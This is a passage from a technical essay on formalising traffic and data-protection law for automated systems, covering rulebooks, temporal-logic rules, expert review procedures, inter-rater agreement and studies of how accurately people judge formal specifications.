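The team tried to reach a shared understanding of terms by agreeing on the basic ones and building the others from them. If a lawyer and an engineer mean the same by "distance", "preceding" and "vehicle", they should also mean the same by "distance to the preceding vehicle". In a real project, programmers, testers and suppliers would also have to agree on the basic terms, because any of them could introduce a different meaning.

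For a vague term, no definite set C(s) exists, so the two sides of the equation can't match exactly. Westhofen and colleagues accept that perfect congruence is unattainable for traffic rules. They aim instead to make it as likely as possible that an expert would agree when the system classifies a scenario as compliant.

The definition also covers only the words that both parties use. The crossing rules written by Salem and colleagues had no term for the "moderate speed" that section 26 requires. An engineer using only the vocabulary of those rules could agree with a lawyer about every word they share, and the car would still approach the crossing too fast. Omissions therefore need a separate check. Congruence also requires the lawyers to agree with one another, which Westhofen and colleagues assume for simplicity.

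### Conflicting needs and rulebooks

Needs that are each clear can still conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway of a German motorway has right of way. But where a lane ends, under the zip rule, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues consider these rules contradictory because the regulation doesn't make the zip rule an exception to right of way. After accidents at such merges, the parties often share the blame.

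Only about 1% of the motorway rules in the German Aerospace Center's study set priorities, so engineers often have to set them themselves. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed doing this with "rulebooks". Salem and colleagues describe a rulebook as a set of legal, ethical and cultural rules in which some rank above others. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned manoeuvre would violate it, and the best plan is the one that conflicts least with the rules, given their ranking.

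Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the edge of a road with a solid centre line, and the car has two options:

| Plan | Too close to the pedestrian by | Over the line by |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay in lane | 0.5 m | 0 m |
| B: move over | 0 m | 0.4 m |

Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that ranks clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane. With that order, the car chooses plan B, which crosses the line to give a pedestrian more room. With the reverse order, it chooses plan A, which stays in lane. If the two rules are unranked, neither plan beats the other. Both orders are logically consistent, so someone has to judge that the pedestrian's safety matters more than staying in lane. That judgement is easy here but would be harder if an oncoming cyclist were close to the line.

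The measures involve judgement too. In a strict, or lexicographic, ranking, a lower rule counts only when the plans are tied on all the higher ones. The car would therefore move a metre over the line to gain one centimetre of clearance. Engineers can prevent this by ignoring very small violations, but then they have to decide what counts as small. Strict rankings are still an active research topic, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

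Bhuiyan and colleagues report that Censi's team tested its approach on 15 rules in three types of scenario, and add that another country would need different priorities. Salem and colleagues doubt that one order of priority can suit every situation. A later version selects the rulebook according to the situation, but Salem and colleagues object that this selection also depends on assumptions, which engineers need to document. A rulebook is therefore useful mainly because it states the chosen order openly, so others can criticise it.

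### The case for translating traffic law directly

Some researchers are much more optimistic about formalisation. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, say that compliance with traffic rules "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break them. They want manufacturers to state the rules explicitly in one place, instead of scattering them through the vehicle's software, and to use formal methods to ensure compliance.

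The motorway study by Maierhofer and colleagues shows how this works. The team took rules from German law, an international convention, court decisions and legal commentaries, restated them in ordinary language that lawyers could review, and then translated them into temporal logic, which can express when something must be true. Their distance rule is roughly:

G [ same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ no cut-in began in the last 3 s → safe distance ]

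G means "at all times". The team applied its rules to more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed limits, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. Direct translation has an advantage here, because no panel of lawyers could examine so many vehicles at every moment. But the study didn't compare the results with lawyers' judgements, so the percentages don't show how well the formulas match the law.

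The results also depend on about two dozen values that the team chose. For two cars travelling at the same speed v, its formula for the safe distance in metres becomes

d = v²/(2 × 10) − v²/(2 × 10.5) + 0.3v

where 10 and 10.5 are the strongest braking of the rear and front cars in m/s², and 0.3 is the reaction time in seconds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), d is about 14 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is what Esterle and colleagues used, it is about 39 metres. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, which would be 65 metres.

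An automated car may be able to react in 0.3 seconds and avoid a collision while following 14 metres behind another car, but the driver in front would probably regard that distance as tailgating. A formula for safe following distance expresses the need to avoid a crash but leaves out that driver's need not to feel threatened.

Good evidence shows that formal rules can change how a car drives. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma and Yu, 2023) added formalised traffic law to a motorway planner. The vehicle's compliance rate rose from 13.85% to 84.46%, and the share of active violations fell to zero. These figures again measure compliance with the rules as the engineers had written them.

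Such teams cover a narrower subset of the law away from motorways. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff tested junction rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, crossings and signals given by police officers, and assumed the car had a clear view. The formulas may be very useful within these limits, but they omit many of the people whose needs are hardest to express.

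Researchers are still developing frameworks for specifying and checking formal traffic rules, such as *MakSafe* (2026), and language models can now do some of the translation. Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their twenty court-derived rules into the programming language Prolog. When prompted to describe the road scene first, it translated 15 correctly, compared with 12 and 11 for two simpler methods. More recent models would presumably make fewer mistakes. But GPT-4.1 often just turned a vague phrase into a term such as "safe_distance" without specifying what distance is safe, and a car can't use such a translation even if it is faithful to the law.

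A fluent formal translation can lose distinctions in the original rule. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code states that drivers must stop behind the line at a stop sign, and then tells them to wait for a safe gap. In *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking*, Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner give an example in which a language model made "waits for a safe gap" a property that is either true or false. The model also classed a driver who doesn't wait as violating the rule, just like one who doesn't stop. Yet the Code marks legal requirements with the word "must", which here applies only to stopping. Sartor and colleagues describe this translation as correct. Their automated checks deal mainly with syntax and structure, so they would not detect the difference between a legal duty and advice.

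Besides criticising direct translation for hiding its assumptions, Salem and colleagues cite German legal literature that questions whether such translations are valid in law.

The legal objection is strongest where a team has replaced a vague term with a number, because a court can still decide that 14 metres was too close. It has little force against a rule such as the ban on reversing on a motorway. The objection about hidden assumptions is somewhat unfair to Maierhofer and colleagues, who published both their numbers and a version in ordinary language. But in their list of values they don't say which came from a court, which from a commentary and which from the team itself, and a lawyer who wants to challenge the 0.3 seconds or the 60 km/h needs to know that.

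## How experts review a safety-relevant specification

The 0.3-second reaction time in the German distance rule shows why a review needs several kinds of expert. A lawyer can say whether a court would accept the short gap that results, but probably doesn't know whether the car can react that fast. A brake engineer can measure that, but neither expert can speak for the driver in front.

Salem and colleagues require an expert evaluation but don't say how the experts should carry it out. Software engineering, the chemical industry and legal informatics all have methods for this.

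### Five questions and who can answer them

Reviewers of a behaviour specification have to answer at least five questions, shown here for the rules about the pedestrian crossing:

| Question | At the crossing | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the knowledge sources cover the needs? | Is section 26 enough without the general duty of care? | traffic lawyers, and groups that represent pedestrians, disabled people and passengers |
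| Is each interpretation defensible? | Does standing near the crossing show an intention to cross? | traffic lawyers, and researchers who study pedestrians |
| Does the specification settle conflicts acceptably? | How many unnecessary stops are worth one avoided collision? | the people affected, regulators, and whoever is accountable for the decision |
| Are the domain assumptions true? | Can the car detect someone behind a parked van in time? | sensor and brake engineers, accident researchers |
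| Is the behaviour right in concrete scenarios? | What should the car do if the pedestrian waves it on? | driving examiners, safety engineers, ordinary road users |

Salem and colleagues suggest supplementing the road traffic regulation with court cases and non-legal sources such as the German ethics committee's recommendations.

Expertise helps least with conflicts. A traffic researcher may be able to predict how many rear-end collisions the unnecessary stops will cause, but that doesn't give them more right than a passenger or a pedestrian to decide whether the trade-off is fair. Participants in the SLEEC case studies had to make similar decisions about what their rules needed to prevent.

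One question can also need two experts in turn. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe a car approaching a crosswalk. Safety engineers may want to monitor the probability that the car overlooks a pedestrian. Specialists in the detection software then point out that nobody can measure it directly during a drive, and propose substitutes such as the software's own uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. Schubert and colleagues recommend a process that assigns each activity to a named role and has a coordinator document the decisions. They designed it for performance indicators, but the same division of labour would suit a review of behaviour rules.

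### Reading the specification

In a **walkthrough**, the author leads colleagues through the document, usually one scenario at a time, and they interrupt with questions. This takes little effort, and newcomers learn the specification along the way. But listeners who follow the author's reasoning easily adopt the same assumptions. If the author says "here the pedestrian is near the crossing", few people will ask what "near" means.

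Michael Fagan of IBM described a stricter procedure in 1976, which engineers now call a **Fagan inspection**:

1. The author gives the team an overview of the material.
2. Each member studies it alone.
3. At a meeting, someone other than the author paraphrases the material piece by piece. The team records errors but doesn't try to fix them.
4. The author corrects the errors.
5. A moderator checks every correction, and calls a new inspection if the author had to change more than about 5% of the material.

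The reader's paraphrase is particularly useful for formal axioms. If the reader restates the third crossing rule as "anyone standing around near the crossing wants to cross", an author who meant only the zone right next to the crossing will notice the difference. Keeping the search for errors separate from fixing them also matters, because a team that starts debating a repair often stops looking for further errors.

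Preparation is the weak point. A reviewer who has only skimmed the document can still sit through the meeting and nod. David Parnas and David Weiss, who worked on flight software for the US Navy, proposed the **active design review** in 1985 to prevent this. They split one large review into several small ones, choose reviewers with the right knowledge for each, and have the authors put questions to the reviewers. The reviewers can answer these questions only by using the document. For the crossing rules, the questions might change like this:

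| Question a reviewer can answer without reading | Question that requires reading |
|---|---|
| Is the definition of "near" clear? | Mark on this drawing every place where a pedestrian counts as near the crossing. |
| Do the rules cover wheelchair users? | Which rule makes the car stop for a wheelchair user, and which facts does it need? |
| Are the rules about stopping complete? | The pedestrian turns round and walks off. Which rule lets the car drive on? |

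The drawing would probably have exposed the fault in the crossing rules, because a lawyer's marks would not have matched the engineers' grid.

**Perspective-based reading**, which Victor Basili and colleagues tested in the 1990s, gives each reader a role and something to produce from the same document. A reader in the role of a user describes how someone would use the system, a designer sketches a design, and a tester writes test cases. A tester who tries to write a test for "near" needs a distance and finds that the specification has none. For an automated car, it would make sense to add the roles of passenger, pedestrian and police officer. However, a reader playing a role may miss needs that someone who has them would notice. An engineer who reads the rules "as a wheelchair user" may not realise that a real wheelchair user has to cross two metres away from the markings because that is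 where the kerb is dropped.

### Guide words and scenarios

Reading methods start from what the specification contains. Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong, so it is better suited to finding omissions. Chemical engineers developed the best-known method, the hazard and operability study or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team takes each intended action, combines it with a fixed list of guide words and asks what each combination could mean. Applied to "stop before the crossing when a pedestrian intends to cross", the list might produce:

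| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car doesn't stop | The lines have worn away, so no rule identifies the crossing |
| Late | The car stops on the crossing | Someone steps out from behind a van |
| More | The car stays stopped too long | The person is waiting for a bus |
| As well as | The car stops and also blocks a tram line | The tracks run just before the crossing |
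| Other than | The car changes lane instead of stopping | Another rule prefers to keep the traffic moving |

For every plausible deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and any rule that deals with it. All of these deviations can occur without a component failing, so they are candidates for specification insufficiencies. The guide words make the team consider cases it would otherwise skip, but people still have to fill in the second and third columns, and a team in a city without trams may leave the fourth row blank.

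Reviewers can also judge behaviour directly in scenarios. This works best when somebody describes each scenario in ordinary words and pictures, without the specification's vocabulary. The reviewers then write down what the vehicle should do and why, before they learn what the specification prescribes. If they see the prescribed behaviour first, they tend to look for reasons to accept it. The reviewers' own reasons are worth recording even when their answers match the specification, because a faulty rule can still prescribe the correct behaviour in a particular scenario.

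Bhuiyan and colleagues did something similar with their formal version of the Queensland overtaking rules. They built a program that checks compliance with the rules, and asked ordinary drivers and specialists to judge 40 overtaking manoeuvres. Each of the eight traffic scenarios had five manoeuvres: one clearly legal, one clearly illegal and three borderline. For the borderline manoeuvres, the team chose values, such as distances, that were close to the program's threshold.

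| Manoeuvres | Agreement with the program on legality | Agreement on the reason for illegality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clear | 84% | 86% |
| 24 borderline | 59% | about 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues take the second row as a sign that the borderline cases were borderline, and call the formalisation promising. An average of 59% could mean that the participants split roughly six to four on every manoeuvre, in which case the threshold lies in a grey area, as intended. But it could also mean that they were unanimous on every manoeuvre and sided with the program on only 14 of the 24, in which case the threshold is wrong in ten cases that people find easy. To tell these apart, a study has to report how much the participants agreed with one another as well as with the program.

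In the clear cases, 84% of judgements agreed with the program, so about one in six went against it on manoeuvres that the designers considered obvious. These disagreements could be careless answers or a sign that drivers and the formal rule differ on something basic, and the average can't distinguish between the two.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards by automotive safety integrity level, from A, the least demanding, to D. For checking safety requirements, it recommends walkthroughs most strongly at level A and inspections most strongly at levels B to D. It also defines three grades of reviewer independence. The lowest requires someone other than the author, the middle requires someone from another team with a different direct superior, and the highest requires someone whose department is independent in management,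 resources and authority to release the product. A review of the hazard analysis needs the highest grade at every integrity level.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, so a car that correctly follows a bad rule about crossings falls under ISO 21448. A company can still sensibly use ISO 26262's grades of independence for its behaviour specification.

The aviation guidance ARP4754 is more relevant because its validation covers the requirements themselves. Its methods include tracing each requirement to its source, analysis, modelling, tests, comparison with similar systems already in service, and engineering review. For the two most critical levels, where failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, someone independent of the requirements' author must do the validation. That person examines the rationale for a requirement as well as its wording, so the author must have written the rationale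 down.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. An independent assessor must examine the safety case, but the standard prescribes no particular review method. The assessor may work for the same company as the developers if the company protects the assessor's independence. The standard also has long lists of hazards, pitfalls and road users, which serve much the same purpose as guide words. Developers must address the listed items or give reasons for leaving them out.

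All three documents define independence mainly by the reviewer's place in the organisation. This protects a reviewer from a boss who wants the product released but doesn't ensure that the reviewer thinks differently. Two lawyers in separate departments who consult the same commentary on section 26 will probably overlook the same exception. A review team therefore also needs variety in training and experience, which is harder to put in a standard.

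### What reviewers see

Few traffic lawyers can read the Semantic Web Rule Language, so someone has to present the rules in another form. That form affects which faults a reviewer can find.

Salem and colleagues' Causal Behavior Graphs show facts as boxes and rules as arrows. One chain runs from "valid crossing" and "pedestrian near crossing" to "intention to cross" and then to "stop". A lawyer can point at an arrow and dispute it. Salem and colleagues found the graphs useful both for showing the rules to legal experts and for learning from them which facts and rules were missing. However, a box doesn't show how its fact is defined. "Pedestrian near crossing" looks the same whether it covers one zone or four, so the graph needs a drawing of the zones beside it.

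For systems engineers, the team used a sequence diagram in SysML, a graphical language that many of them already know. Each object, such as the car, the pedestrian or the blue sign, has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines show facts passing from one object to another. Engineers can link the diagram to the parts of the vehicle that must detect each fact. However, as Salem and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram no longer shows which facts lead to which others, so a lawyer with only this diagram would see that the car stops but not why.

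Another option is structured natural language, which uses ordinary words in fixed sentence patterns. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, recommend it as a stage between a highway code and logic. Their own method has three manual steps:

1. List the terms in a rule, compare them with standard vocabularies for automated driving, and flag the fuzzy ones.
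2. Cut the rule down to its essential content.
3. Write what remains in first-order logic.

Specialists in automated driving have to flag the terms that need further definition before a machine can use them, such as "sufficiently clear ahead" and "suitable gap" in rule 162 of the UK Highway Code. The second step, removing inessential phrases, deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Whoever decides that a phrase is inessential has interpreted the law, and the phrase is then missing from everything reviewers see later. Reviewers should have the original sentence next to the shortened one, with the deleted words still legible.

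Programmers can write the rules with a lawyer at the same desk instead of preparing a document for lawyers to review afterwards. Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for legislation, to support this. A Catala file contains the text of the law with the code for each article directly below it, and the language follows the usual legal pattern of a general rule with exceptions. As the two go through the statute together, the lawyer can object to an interpretation as soon as the programmer makes it.

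According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has used Catala to code parts of its tax law, though most projects that turn legislation into code are still pilots. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Merigoux and colleagues found interpretive "micro-choices" in the rules for housing benefits. They used legal analysis and interviews, without comparing program outputs. Such choices are easy to miss in an ordinary review because each looks like a technical detail.

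A pair at one desk can also talk each other into the same mistake. Someone who wasn't there still needs to read the result.

### Reviewing formal versions of the GDPR

The most detailed published procedures for having lawyers check formal rules concern the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, in *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, worked with a large set of GDPR rules written in a logic of obligations and permissions. Even computer scientists needed several explanations before they understood these formulas, so the procedure begins by translating a formula into readable text. Legal evaluators check the text, and an analyst turns their feedback into a report for the people who wrote the formulas. The cycle repeats until both sides are satisfied.

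The evaluators' questions are specific enough to use elsewhere. Does the formula match the article in expressing an obligation or a permission? Does it include every legal concept the article mentions or implies? Is any part of its meaning missing or wrong?

Such questions can reveal mismatches like the one between Article 7(1) and its formula. The article requires a controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to be able to demonstrate that a person consented if the processing relies on consent. The formula applies this duty only if the controller has nominated a processor, a separate party that handles data on its behalf. Read literally, it imposes no duty on a shop that keeps its own mailing list without a processor. A lawyer can easily spot "Processor" in the readable version, which lists it among the concepts that are in the formula but not in the article, whereas in the original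 XML file it is one of dozens of coded lines.

Bartolini and colleagues tested only whether lawyers could read the translations. Four legal evaluators, two of whom knew the relevant kind of logic, looked at two GDPR provisions in three versions. They answered questions such as whether they could identify the premise and whether they understood the meaning.

| Version | All four evaluators | The two without logic training |
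|---|---|---|
| Original XML with comments | 60.6% "no" | 100% "no" |
| Automatic translation | 59.1% "no" | 54.5% "no" |
| Translation edited by hand | 97.7% "yes" | 95.5% "yes" |

The difference between the first and last rows is large enough to be convincing even with four people. But the evaluators rated their own understanding. One question asked them to rewrite the formula in their own words and say whether they had succeeded, and the published scores count only whether they said they had. Comparing their versions with the formula would have been a better test, much like an active design review.

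The readable version also depended on hand editing, which doesn't scale to a whole regulation and can hide errors in the formula. An editor who knows the law may unconsciously paraphrase the article instead of the formula, and the lawyers would then approve a text that is more accurate than the formula. In a follow-up, *An Agile Approach to Validate a Formal Representation*, Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos built the checking into an agile process for developing such rule sets, so that lawyers can start before a rule set is finished.

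In *A validation process for a legal formalization method*, Abidi and Libal (2022) try to remove the hand editing. A lawyer marks up the legal text with templates such as "exception", "condition" and "prohibition", and software turns the templates into logic. The templates are also translated back into sentences of the form "X is prohibited" or "X is allowed if Y". The lawyer checks the result by comparing these sentences with the original text, without needing a programmer.

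This is a good way to catch a condition that the lawyer attached to the wrong clause. But the reverse translation that Abidi and Libal define starts from the templates, so it can't reveal an error in the step from templates to logic. They demonstrate the method on an excerpt of the GDPR and report no experiment with other lawyers.

Language models can now write the first draft. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent drafted a scenario, a rule and a list of facts for a GDPR article. Four other agents scored the draft from 0 to 100 on the realism of the scenario, the form of the rule, the logic and the law. The drafting agent revised its work until the average score exceeded 70, and people with legal expertise then reviewed it.

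Averaging the scores is a doubtful choice. A draft that scores 0 on the law and 100, 100 and 90 on the other three counts averages 72.5, so it goes to the human reviewers as if it were nearly finished. A separate minimum for the legal score would prevent this.

The results are more useful as a guide to where reviewers should spend their time. The drafts were most reliable where the law attaches a consequence to an explicit trigger. They failed on absolute rights, narrow exceptions, violations by omission, and the difference between a right and the procedure that protects it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most failures to the choice of what to represent, and few to errors in the logic. A similar list for traffic law would probably include failing to yield, which is also an omission.

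*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) also takes an iterative approach, but aims for rules that a program can enforce while a system is running. Errors matter more here because the program blocks whatever a rule forbids before a lawyer sees the case.

### Several people encode the same law

If two people formalise the same provision independently, the differences between their versions show where the text is open to interpretation. If coding were a literal translation of the law, the two versions should be nearly identical. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers now question the long-held view that coding is literal translation.

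An Australian experiment in late 2020 tested this with three legally trained coders who had already worked together on a larger project. In the first week, each spent up to seven and a half hours encoding four exceptions to copyright infringement, without contact with the others. At the start of the second week, they held a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, and then separately encoded three other sections of the same act. The experimenters measured the similarity of two coders' work as the number of items they shared, divided by the average number of items per coder. Two coders with 40 and 60 terms who share five of them have a similarity of 10%. The average results were:

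| Items compared | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Tidying meant correcting details such as capital letters, verb tenses and rule structure. Agreeing on terms clearly helped, but how much is unknown because the experiment involved three people and used different provisions each week. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports different figures for the first week of the same experiment. It gives about 50% for terms but only 3% for rules when items are matched by meaning. The percentages evidently depend heavily on what counts as a match.

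Many of the differences had no legal significance. One coder used a single term for "research or study", and another split it into several. A rule of the form "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but a program that compares text counts them as different. Comparing the encodings' verdicts on the same scenarios would therefore be more informative than comparing their text. If one encoding permits an act and the other forbids it in the same scenario, the difference is real, and the team can take that scenario to a lawyer.

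The meeting in the second week also made mistaken terms harder to detect. Before it, a mistaken term in one coder's work would have stood out against the other two. Afterwards, all three used the agreed terms, so a mistake in those terms would have increased the measured similarity. A team that wants both shared terms and a way to catch such mistakes could encode a sample separately, compare the results, and only then agree on terms.

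Reviewers have no reference answer to settle the remaining differences. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* points out that only a court can authoritatively interpret a legal provision, and only when the provision matters in a dispute before it.

### Estimates in rounds

Some disagreements are about quantities, such as what share of the people standing at a crossing are about to cross. Where possible, somebody should go and count. If there isn't time, a team can use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

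Suppose five experts estimate that share at 40, 55, 60, 65 and 95%. The summary shows that the expert who answered 95% was thinking of a crossing outside a school, while the one who answered 40% was thinking of a bus stop. It is then better to ask separate questions about schools and bus stops than to press for a compromise near 60%, which would fit neither place.

Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it easier to contradict a famous professor, but participants may still move towards the middle because that is where the others are. A report on the study should therefore include the spread of the first-round answers.

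### Two reviewers and fifty scenarios

Reviewers' verdicts on scenarios need a similar record. In this invented example, two reviewers separately judge whether the behaviour that a specification prescribes is acceptable in each of 50 scenarios:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
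| **Total** | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 scenarios, or 80%. Some of this agreement would occur even if they paid no attention to the scenarios, because both accept most of them. Each accepts 35 of 50, or 70%. Two people who accept 70% at random will both accept in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both reject in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree 58% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

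κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.52 is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb, but that label is not based on how much agreement is needed for a safety decision.

Kappa can also mislead. Suppose the reviewers had both accepted 40 scenarios, each had accepted five that the other rejected, and they had rejected none in common. They would still agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa would fall to about −0.11. *The Law of Stop* (2026), whose two coders reached kappa values between 0.32 and 0.47 on three decisions, explains that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, and recommends reading it alongside the raw percentage. Reviews of behaviour specifications will often have this imbalance, since a competent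 team's rules should be acceptable in most scenarios. The full table of counts is more informative than either kappa or the percentage.

The ten scenarios on which the reviewers disagree are probably the most valuable result of the exercise. The reviewers should explain their verdicts before anyone tries to settle them, because the right next step depends on the cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | Next step |
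|---|---|
| One reviewer misread the scenario | Reword it and have a third person judge it |
| They assumed different facts, such as a wet road | Split it into two scenarios |
| They interpret a rule differently | Ask a traffic lawyer, and record the reading and its source |
| They expect the car or the pedestrian to behave differently | Measure it, or ask a specialist |
| They weigh safety and delay differently | Refer it to whoever is accountable, after hearing the people affected |

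If a disagreement remains, the team can choose the more cautious behaviour, provided it really is more cautious. For example, a sudden stop may protect a pedestrian but endanger a cyclist behind the car. The team can also keep the car away from places where the situation arises.

The original verdicts should stay on file. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), people labelled how language models respond to pressure from users, and one person then ruled on the disputed labels. The agreement coefficient rose from 0.46 to 0.79, but the paper notes that the higher figure largely measures how consistently that person ruled. A specification team that reported only the agreement after discussion would make its scenarios look much less contentious than they were.

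The 30 scenarios that both reviewers accepted need attention too, because some may be faulty. If every rejection was justified, reviewer B found 15 faulty scenarios. Reviewer A independently rejected ten of these, so A detects about two thirds of faulty scenarios. A also found 15 in total. If those 15 are two thirds of the faulty scenarios, there are about 15 ÷ (2/3) = 22.5 overall. The two reviewers together found 20, so about two or three faulty scenarios remain among the 30.

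This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently, and they probably don't. If both learned from the same textbook that pedestrians always cross on the markings, they will overlook the same scenarios, and the true number will be higher than the estimate. The calculation also covers only the 50 scenarios that somebody thought to include. If none includes a wheelchair user, two reviewers can agree on all 50 and still approve rules that leave that person waiting at the kerb.

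## How accurately people judge formal specifications

An expert review helps only if the reviewers notice when a specification is wrong. In studies, people who read the logic themselves did this poorly. It is less clear how far these results apply to a safety review, where experts can discuss scenarios instead of reading formulas alone.

### Capture the flag on a grid

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding any red robots, which never move. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which can express time limits and measured quantities. G[0,20] means "at every moment from 0 to 20" and F[0,20] means "at some moment from 0 to 20".

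For each map and specification, participants chose one of three answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

An invented example shows why this is difficult:

F[0,20] AtFlag ∧ F[0,20] AtHome

The formula doesn't fix the order in which the robot visits the flag and home, although most readers will probably imagine it fetching the flag and carrying it home. A robot that starts at home satisfies the second half of the formula immediately, so it can walk to the flag, stay there and lose. A reader has to rule out every losing plan before approving a specification, whereas finding one is enough to reject it.

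Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This average is higher than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, but lower than the roughly 50% someone would have scored by answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

Participants approved specifications too readily. They approved both valid specifications and those that allowed a loss more often than they rejected them. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Wrongly approving a specification is the worst kind of error for a safety review because it lets a dangerous specification through.

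Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (an effect size of 0.09, where 0.2 already counts as small), so their confidence was little help in telling good judgements from bad ones. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident in both cases. Participants more familiar with formal methods did tend to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

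The experiment also compared three ways of presenting a specification: the raw formula, an indented English version with one condition per line, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. People also struggle to work out everything a set of conditions allows, which is equally hard in English.

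Researchers often claim that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

### Making people show their work

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people judge specifications more accurately when they have to produce examples. In the study's game, a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications, with the logical operators written as words, and answered only "valid" or "invalid".

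The control group answered directly. The other two groups practised "active learning", so they had to steer the robot through example plans before answering. An answer of "valid" required three plans that satisfied the specification and won, while "invalid" required one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked each plan and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
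|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. The analysis left out four people who were thinking aloud and eight who had given up, so each group had only about 15 people. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also covered a single session, while most evidence for active learning comes from courses that last months.

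A participant could do everything the exercise required and still approve a bad specification, because three winning plans don't rule out a losing one. When people wrongly approved invalid specifications, their example plans usually satisfied the rules.

One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, they checked whether it could still miss the goal. Reviewers of traffic rules could similarly ask what the worst possible driver could do without breaking any rule.

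Average accuracy was 65% in the second experiment and 45% in the first, but guessing also scores higher with the second experiment's two answers than with the first's three. Participants got about 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score in the second experiment and about 18% in the first. The approval bias didn't recur, since people were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones. The bias may therefore depend on the task.

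### Common misreadings of temporal logic and Z

Other studies have looked at which mistakes people make. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began theirs after a roboticist introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) incorrectly in a talk and nobody in the audience objected. LTL has operators for "always" and "eventually" but none for time limits. The team asked researchers who had used LTL and students of applied logic to translate between formulas and English.

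| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In traffic terms, the difference is between these two formulas:

PedestrianCrossing → Stop

G (PedestrianCrossing → Stop)

The first formula applies only at the start of the scenario. If the pedestrian steps out a second later, the car can keep driving without violating the formula. A reviewer who reads it as an ordinary English sentence will probably add the missing "always" without noticing.

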